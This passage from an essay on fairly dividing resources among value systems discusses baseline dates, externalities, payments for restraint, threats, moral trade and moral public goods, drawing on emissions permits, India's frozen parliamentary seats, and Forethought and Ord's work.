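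A simple comparison suggests that receiving more permits led facilities to pollute more, since those with 10 percent more permits had 4 to 5 percent more emissions. But regulators had given more permits to facilities that already polluted heavily or would find it expensive to stop. Fowlie and Perloff avoided this problem by comparing facilities that the program had randomly assigned to two schedules. According to J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, one group received 15 percent more permits than the other in the first half of each year, with no detectable difference in emissions.

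This fits the theory that a facility will cut its pollution whenever that costs less than a permit, however many permits it got for free, because it can sell the ones it doesn't use. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect. They also measure what recipients do with their shares, not whether anyone tried to influence the allocation before 1994.

### Newcomers and claimants that have died out

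A frozen list needs a rule for value systems that arise later. If newcomers get nothing, they have to buy resources or persuade someone to give them some. If each gets a full budget, existing claimants can gain by creating newcomers, just as they could by splitting.

The arranger can avoid this by letting people take their part of a budget with them. If a tenth of a church's members leave to found a new one, they take a tenth of its tokens. This doesn't settle what people born after the date should get, and giving each of them a new allotment would reward whichever group has the most children.

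Emission schemes have handled new plants in different ways. The American program against acid rain gave free permits to existing plants and made new ones buy theirs. The European scheme reserved some free permits for new plants, based on their capacity. Several studies that Branger and colleagues review found that such a reserve acts as a subsidy for building new plants. Another found that taking permits away from plants that close can keep old and inefficient ones running for too long. A list of value systems could have the same problem. If a movement lost its budget when its last members left, somebody would have a reason to keep it going on paper.

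### From conduct to values

These cases are only partial analogies, because they concern records of what people did. A farmer can plant corn to build a record without coming to care about corn, and a company can make unwanted clinker in the same way. Both are closer to an agent that misreports its values than to one that changes them. They can go back to normal as soon as the record is complete, whereas an agent that has changed its values may not want to.

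The figures therefore measure how readily people act to improve a future share, but not how readily they would change what they want. Most people can't choose their values the way they choose a crop, so the response might be much smaller. It could be larger for a movement that controls what its members learn, especially if the movement would give up nothing comparable to a season's soybeans.

None of the cases shows what it is like to live with frozen preferences either. A farmer who is recorded as growing cotton but now grows soybeans gets money, which is equally useful for growing either. In the running example, by contrast, the first claimant gets three quarters of the y after its preferences have changed and it wants x.

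### The objection from entrenchment

Fixing shares at an earlier date also preserves the advantages people had then, including those they did not deserve. Fishing quotas usually depend on past catches, and Beder, in *Equity, participation, precautionary principles applied*, objects that this gives the largest quotas to those who fished the most and did so least sustainably. Coppess similarly complains that farm payments can leave two farmers who grow the same crops with different incomes because of what somebody planted on their land decades ago.

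India's parliament is perhaps the clearest case. In 1976, Indira Gandhi's government stopped adjusting each state's number of seats to its population, and a later amendment extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina (2026), in *Delimitation After Defeat*, calculate that about 44 of the 543 seats in the lower house would now belong to a different state if seats were allocated by population. Since 1971, the population of Bihar has grown by about 215 percent and that of Kerala by 70 percent. Because the seats have not changed, a Kerala resident's representation has risen by about 85 percent relative to a Bihar resident's.

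The freeze had a purpose very close to the one in this debate. If seats followed population, states that lowered their birth rates would lose influence to those that didn't. Surya and Sriram (2026), in *Issues for Consideration*, note that the government justified the extension as a way to motivate states to stabilize their populations. They estimate that reallocating seats by the 2011 census, with the house at about its present size, would reduce Tamil Nadu from 39 seats to 32 and Kerala from 20 to 15, while Uttar Pradesh would rise from 80 to 89.

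Fixing shares at an earlier date is a serious reply to the objection, because a share that follows current numbers rewards whoever increases those numbers. But the reply gets weaker with time, since most Indians alive today were born after 1971, and a young voter in Bihar had no part in the decisions that the freeze was supposed to discourage.

Another defense is that people made plans under the old rules and deserve compensation when the rules change. Branger and colleagues explain that this was the original reason for giving free pollution permits to the owners of existing plants. This defense supports a share that lasts long enough to cover the loss, but does little to justify one that lasts forever.

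Equal budgets avoid part of the problem, because the date then fixes only which value systems count as claimants, and being rich or popular at the time gives them no advantage. But a value system that didn't yet exist is still left out, and a sect with a hundred members gets as much as a religion with a billion. An arranger who finds this equality unacceptable has to let size count, and then the choice of date matters a great deal.

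The longer a freeze lasts, the more people it disadvantages and the more pressure there is to end it. In April 2026, the Indian parliament defeated bills that would have enlarged the lower house and allowed seats to be redistributed. Unless the constitution changes, the seats will follow population again after the next census, which will count people as of March 1, 2027. Announcing that date in advance is fairly safe, since no state can raise many new residents by then.

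Tillin and colleagues describe a compromise India used after the 1971 census: adding enough seats to give underrepresented states the seats they were due without taking any from other states. This works for a parliament, though each seat then carries less weight. An arranger dividing land or galaxies can't create more of them, but could keep some in reserve.

Suppose that, in the running example, the arranger freezes the division of four fifths of each resource and later divides the last fifth in a separate equal-budget market, using the claimants' exponents at that time. The first claimant can then gain at most about 1.2 percent by a strategic change after the baseline date, compared with 3.8 percent if nothing is frozen. If it instead sincerely comes to share the second claimant's exponents, it values its bundle at 0.371, which is better than the 0.329 under a complete freeze but still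 far below 0.5. Leaving more than a fifth for the later market would treat sincere converts better, but it would also let claimants gain more from strategic changes.

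## What if value systems care how others use their shares?

Equal budgets, equal splits and baseline dates determine what each claimant gets, and the claimant can then use its share as it likes. The results about these methods assume that claimants care only about their own shares, but moral views often also cover what others do with theirs. For example, opponents of factory farming object to it on anyone's land, and people who value old forests are glad when a rival protects one. Economists call these effects on others externalities.

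### How the market can waste something

Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026), in *When Do Markets Work?*, study markets with externalities. In an equal-budget version of their first example, two claimants have 100 tokens each and share one unit of farmland (x) and one of forest (y). Both care equally about the two, but the first also benefits from the second's forest, 70 percent as much as from its own:

u₁ = √(x₁ · (y₁ + 0.7y₂)) and u₂ = √(x₂ · y₂).

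If each claimant takes the other's holdings as given, the market clears when farmland costs 117.5 tokens and forest costs 82.5. The first claimant buys 57 percent of the farmland and 39 percent of the forest, and gets a utility of 0.686. The second buys the rest and gets a utility of 0.508.

This division is inefficient. Suppose the first claimant trades 0.15 of the forest for 0.05 of the farmland. The second claimant's utility rises by about 5 percent. The first's also rises, by about 1 percent, because it keeps 70 percent of the benefit of any forest it gives away. The usual proof of efficiency assumes that a claimant can gain only by getting a bundle outside its budget, but here part of the first claimant's gain comes from a change in the other's bundle.

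Externalities don't always cause waste. If the second claimant also got 70 percent of the benefit of the first claimant's forest, both would overestimate by the same factor what they lose by giving forest away, and the market would be efficient. In Li and colleagues' model, efficiency requires the ratio between any two claimants' influence, counting direct and indirect effects, to be the same for every resource.

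Personalized prices, which economists call Lindahl prices, can restore efficiency by making each claimant pay towards the others' holdings according to how much it benefits from them. In the example, the second claimant gets all the forest, each claimant pays half of the forest's 100-token price, and they split the farmland evenly. But the first claimant's utility falls from 0.686 to 0.592, because it now pays for a benefit it used to get free. Li and colleagues warn that Lindahl prices can leave some people worse off in this way.

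These prices also give the first claimant a reason to stop caring about the second's forest. If it did, or pretended to, each claimant would get half of everything, and the first's utility by its original values would rise 10 percent to 0.652.

### Envy when others' bundles matter

The earlier argument that an equal-budget market is free of envy compares only bundles. It leaves out what the other claimant would do with the bundle it got instead.

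Suppose a conservation group and a logging company have 100 tokens each, and a wetland and a forest cost 100 tokens each. The group values owning the wetland at 6 points and the forest at 5, and the company's values are the reverse. The group buys the wetland and the company buys the forest, so neither values the other's bundle above its own. But the company will cut down the forest, which lowers the group's total by 4 points, whereas it would leave the wetland alone. The group therefore ends up with 2 points, but would have 5 if the two swapped.

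Under the standard definition for such cases, one claimant envies another if it would prefer the whole division that would result from the two swapping bundles. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) credits this definition to Velez. By this definition, the group envies the company. *Externalities in Chore Division* (2023) describes a stricter test, swap stability, which requires that no claimant would gain if any two claimants swapped bundles. Under this test, the group could also complain that the forest went to the company instead of to some third party.

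The floor also gives less protection. A claimant can still obtain an equal share of every resource, but that no longer guarantees it any particular level of utility, because there is no limit to how much it may mind what others do with the rest.

Caring about others need not affect what anyone buys. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) prove in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* that if people's rankings of their own bundles don't depend on what others have, prices and holdings are the same as if everyone were selfish. An arranger therefore can't tell from purchases who objects to what. If such a claimant acquires a new objection, prices don't change, so it can profit from the objection only through a deal outside the market.

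### Paying a claimant to abstain

Suppose animal welfarists and a group of settlers each hold 50 percent of the resources. The settlers mainly want to build towns, but they also plan some factory farms. They would give up the farms in exchange for anything above 2 percentage points of the resources, and the welfarists would transfer up to 8 points to prevent the farms. If the two groups agree on the midpoint, the welfarists transfer 5 points, a tenth of their share.

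The original budgets were equal and did not depend on preferences, but the final holdings are 55 and 45 percent. If the settlers had never wanted farms, both sides would have kept 50 percent. The payment also depends on how strongly each side feels. If the settlers became so fond of farming that they would need at least 6 points to give it up, the midpoint payment would rise from 5 points to 7.

So if the settlers acquired their taste for factory farming on purpose, they have gained from it. They are also less likely than usual to use the larger share for the wrong things, because the deal forbids them to act on their new taste. They can use all 55 points for towns, 10 percent more than they would have had. By comparison, the first claimant in the running example could gain only 3.8 percent by moving prices.

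The gain from moving prices usually shrinks as more claimants join, but this gain can grow. Suppose the settlers are one of a hundred claimants with 1 percent each, and all the others object to the farms. If each of the 99 gives the settlers a tenth of its budget, the settlers end up with 10.9 percent. Collecting that much would be difficult, though, because each objector would prefer to let the others contribute.

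### Sincere plans, plans adopted for payment, and threats

Whether such a payment is good depends on why the settlers plan to build farms. They may have wanted farms all along. They may have come to want them because they expected someone to pay them to give them up. Or they may not want farms and be threatening to build them only to extract a payment.

| | If nobody could ever pay | If the welfarists refuse to pay |
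|---|---|---|
| Sincere plan | The settlers build farms | They build farms because they want them |
| Plan adopted for the payment | No farms | They build farms if their values really changed, but not if they were pretending |
| Threat | No farms | Building farms would hurt the settlers too, but they may have bound themselves to do it |

If the plan is sincere, the deal helps both sides. The welfarists lose 5 points instead of 8, and the settlers gain 5 instead of 2. In the other two cases the welfarists also lose 5, but they would have lost nothing if payments had been impossible.

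An arranger who could inspect the settlers' minds would recognize a threat, because the settlers wouldn't want the farms. A taste acquired to get paid is harder to detect, because the settlers do want the farms, and only the taste's history distinguishes it from an ordinary one. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* treats both as threats, warning that groups could either modify themselves or commit themselves to produce things that others consider bad unless those others hand over resources.

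### Moral trade and the trust it needs

Payments for sincere plans are a kind of what the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each thinks the world is better for it. In another, Rebecca and Christopher are each about to give $1,000, she to a gun rights charity and he to a gun control charity. Since their donations would roughly cancel out, they both give to Oxfam instead.

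These deals require two kinds of trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping his side of the bargain, which Ord calls factual trust. Receipts, inspections and money held in escrow can help. She also needs to know that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Ord thinks contract law can't provide this, and even Paul may not know what he would have done. If Rebecca had meant to give to Oxfam all along, she could falsely claim that she had planned to support gun rights, and Christopher would withdraw $1,000 from gun control and get nothing in return.

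Paying the settlers not to build farms requires a further kind of counterfactual trust. The welfarists need to know that the settlers would build farms if nobody paid them not to, and that they would have wanted farms even if there had never been any prospect of payment. Ord suggests trading with friends or people of known character, over short periods. That advice is sensible for Victoria and Paul but of little use to rival blocs dividing resources once and for all.

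Ord considers someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He compares this to insurance, which can make people careless, and accepts that such behavior could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. But he doubts it would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did harm.

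This seems too optimistic. Once the settlers really want farms, the welfarists gain by paying 5 points to avoid a loss of 8, even if they know that a general practice of paying encourages such plans. To stop paying, they would have to commit in advance to refusing, and accept some farms to make that commitment credible. If there were many objectors, all of them would have to do this.

According to Tomasik, offering people money to give up something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, although they may accept something else sacred in exchange. Some claimants may therefore refuse to trade restraint for tokens on the issues they feel most strongly about.

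### When threats outweigh the gains from compromise

In a 2025 Forethought essay on compromise, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine that Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob must either let the animals suffer or give up resources to uses he doesn't value. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

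A few threats can do a lot of damage if they are carried out. Suppose they use 1 percent of all resources, and the other 99 percent goes to good uses. If bad outcomes count as much as good ones, the future is worth 99 − 1, or 98 percent of its maximum. But if a unit of resources used for the worst outcomes does a hundred times as much harm as a unit put to good use does good, the total is 99 − 100, which is worse than nothing. Forethought also points out that people with better values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

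The gains from compromise can be much smaller than this. Suppose two people each control a galaxy. One values pleasure and the other freedom, both in direct proportion to the resources used. If they find a way to use both galaxies that satisfies each of them almost completely, each gets about twice as much of what they value as before. Two equal claimants of this kind can't gain more than that by serving both aims at once, but a threat can leave either of them worse off than if they had nothing.

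It is much less clear how likely such threats are. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the question in depth and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage them. Their arithmetic also depends heavily on how bad the worst outcomes are compared with how good the best ones are. Still, a division that protects everyone's budget does nothing to rule out threats, since Alice can use her own equal share to threaten others.

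### Shared goods under separate budgets

Other people's shares can also produce things that everybody wants. A moral public good, such as the relief of poverty, is something that many people value for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help the poor if everyone else did too.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with ten billion people who have $10,000 each. They can spend it on basic needs, on private projects that nobody else values, or on a shared good that everyone values. Each person's utility is

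√x + 0.025y + (5 · 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is their spending on basic needs, y their spending on private projects, and g everybody's total spending on the shared good. A dollar does five billion times as much for a person when they spend it on a private project as when they spend it on the shared good. With separate budgets, everyone therefore spends $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on private projects, for a utility of 260, and the shared good gets nothing.

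If they all agreed to match one another, each dollar a person gave would bring ten billion dollars to the shared good and add 0.05 to that person's utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on a private project. Everyone would then do best to spend $100 on basic needs and give $9,900, which would raise each person's utility to 505.

Suppose an organizer asks for contributions only from those who say they care about the shared good. A person who denies caring keeps the $10,000 and still benefits from what everyone else gives, for a utility of 755. A person who really stops caring gains just as much, judged by their original values. This also avoids the usual danger of a real change, because those values would have put the money into private projects anyway. But if everyone does this, each person's utility falls back to 260.

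Contracts don't easily solve this problem. People could sign an agreement that takes effect only if everyone who cares about the shared good joins, but a single mistaken or stubborn person would block it. If only 90 percent have to join, each person is tempted to leave it to the others. Forethought modeled such a contract, under which each signer pays $1. With 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1 percent of a dollar spent on themselves, it succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.1 percent, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. If those 100 million people value it at only 0.001 percent, it almost never succeeds, even though each signer would get a benefit worth $900 for $1.

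A contract that requires everyone to join might work if the organizer knew everybody's values and people were perfectly rational. But the organizer would then leave out anyone who didn't care how others use their shares, so people would have a reason to stop caring before the offer came. To prevent this, the organizer could commit to including everyone who had ever cared. Someone who had changed would then refuse to sign, the deal would collapse, and they would have gained nothing by changing. However, people may change first and leave the organizer to decide whether to go ahead without them. Forethought describes this as a race to commit and suspects it may have no solution.

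A matching scheme wouldn't lead everyone to give more. Some people, like claimants with Cobb-Douglas values, spend a fixed fraction of their money on moral causes however much good it does.

### Four remedies and the trades they block

An arranger can ban payments for restraint, limit what anyone may do with a share, allow payments only for plans that existed at an earlier date, or fund shared goods jointly.

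| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on payments for restraint | Plans adopted for payment, and threats that demand payment | Nobody can pay others to give up sincere plans |
| Limits on use | Abhorrent uses, whatever the motive | Owners can't buy others' consent to a banned use |
| Payment only for plans held at an earlier date | Profit from plans adopted later | Nobody can pay others to give up sincere plans formed later |
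| Equal levy for shared goods | Gains from ceasing to care, or pretending to | People who don't want the shared good must help pay for it |

A ban on payments protects the welfarists from settlers who would adopt a plan just to be paid, but it also stops the welfarists from paying off settlers who sincerely want farms. Suppose the settlers will always adopt the plan if it would earn them a payment. The welfarists then lose 5 points when payments are legal. Under a ban, they lose 8 if the settlers would have wanted farms anyway, and nothing otherwise. The ban is better for the welfarists on average if the chance that the settlers sincerely want farms is below five eighths. But it is hard to enforce, because the welfarists could disguise a payment of 5 points by buying a plot worth 1 point from the settlers for 6. To prevent this, the arranger would have to supervise ordinary trade too.

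Limits on use deal with all three kinds of plan. If nobody may build factory farms, the settlers have nothing to sell and no way to carry out the threat. But some banned uses would benefit their owners more than they would harm everyone else. If the farms were worth 12 points to the settlers and did 8 points of harm by the welfarists' values, the settlers could transfer 10 points to the welfarists in exchange for permission, and both would be better off. An absolute ban prevents this trade. Forethought worries that majorities will ban things that only a minority values highly, and cites laws against psychedelic drugs as an example.

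The limits also mustn't depend on how strongly anyone objects. With a ban, the welfarists get what they would have given up 5 points for, and they keep the points. If the arranger banned whatever caused enough offense, claimants would gain by becoming easier to offend. A short list of uses that nearly everyone already abhors, fixed before the division, carries less of this risk.

Allowing payments only for old plans keeps more of the benefits of moral trade. If the settlers had planned their farms by the baseline date, the welfarists could pay them to drop those plans, but nobody could profit from a plan invented later. Plans may be easier to date than values, since plans can leave evidence, such as a half-built farm or a signed lease. But this rule has the usual drawbacks of a baseline date. For example, if the settlers sincerely come to want farms a decade later, the welfarists can't pay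 them not to build any.

For shared goods, Forethought tentatively favors governments that tax everyone and let people vote on how to spend the money. In the example with ten billion people, a tax of $9,900 per person would give everyone who values the shared good a utility of 505, and nobody could lower their tax by caring less about it. But a person who had never valued the good would fall from 260 to 10. A smaller tax would reduce that loss but fund less of the shared good. Voters could still gain by misstating which shared goods they want, as they could in the simulations of budget votes described earlier.

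A joint fund doesn't remove the problem of threats either. Forethought notes that a group that can coordinate may be easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. In the example with a hundred claimants, the settlers had to collect from 99 separate objectors, each of whom hoped the others would pay. A fund that could buy restraint for all of them would make collecting much easier, so the arranger would do better to forbid the fund from making such payments.
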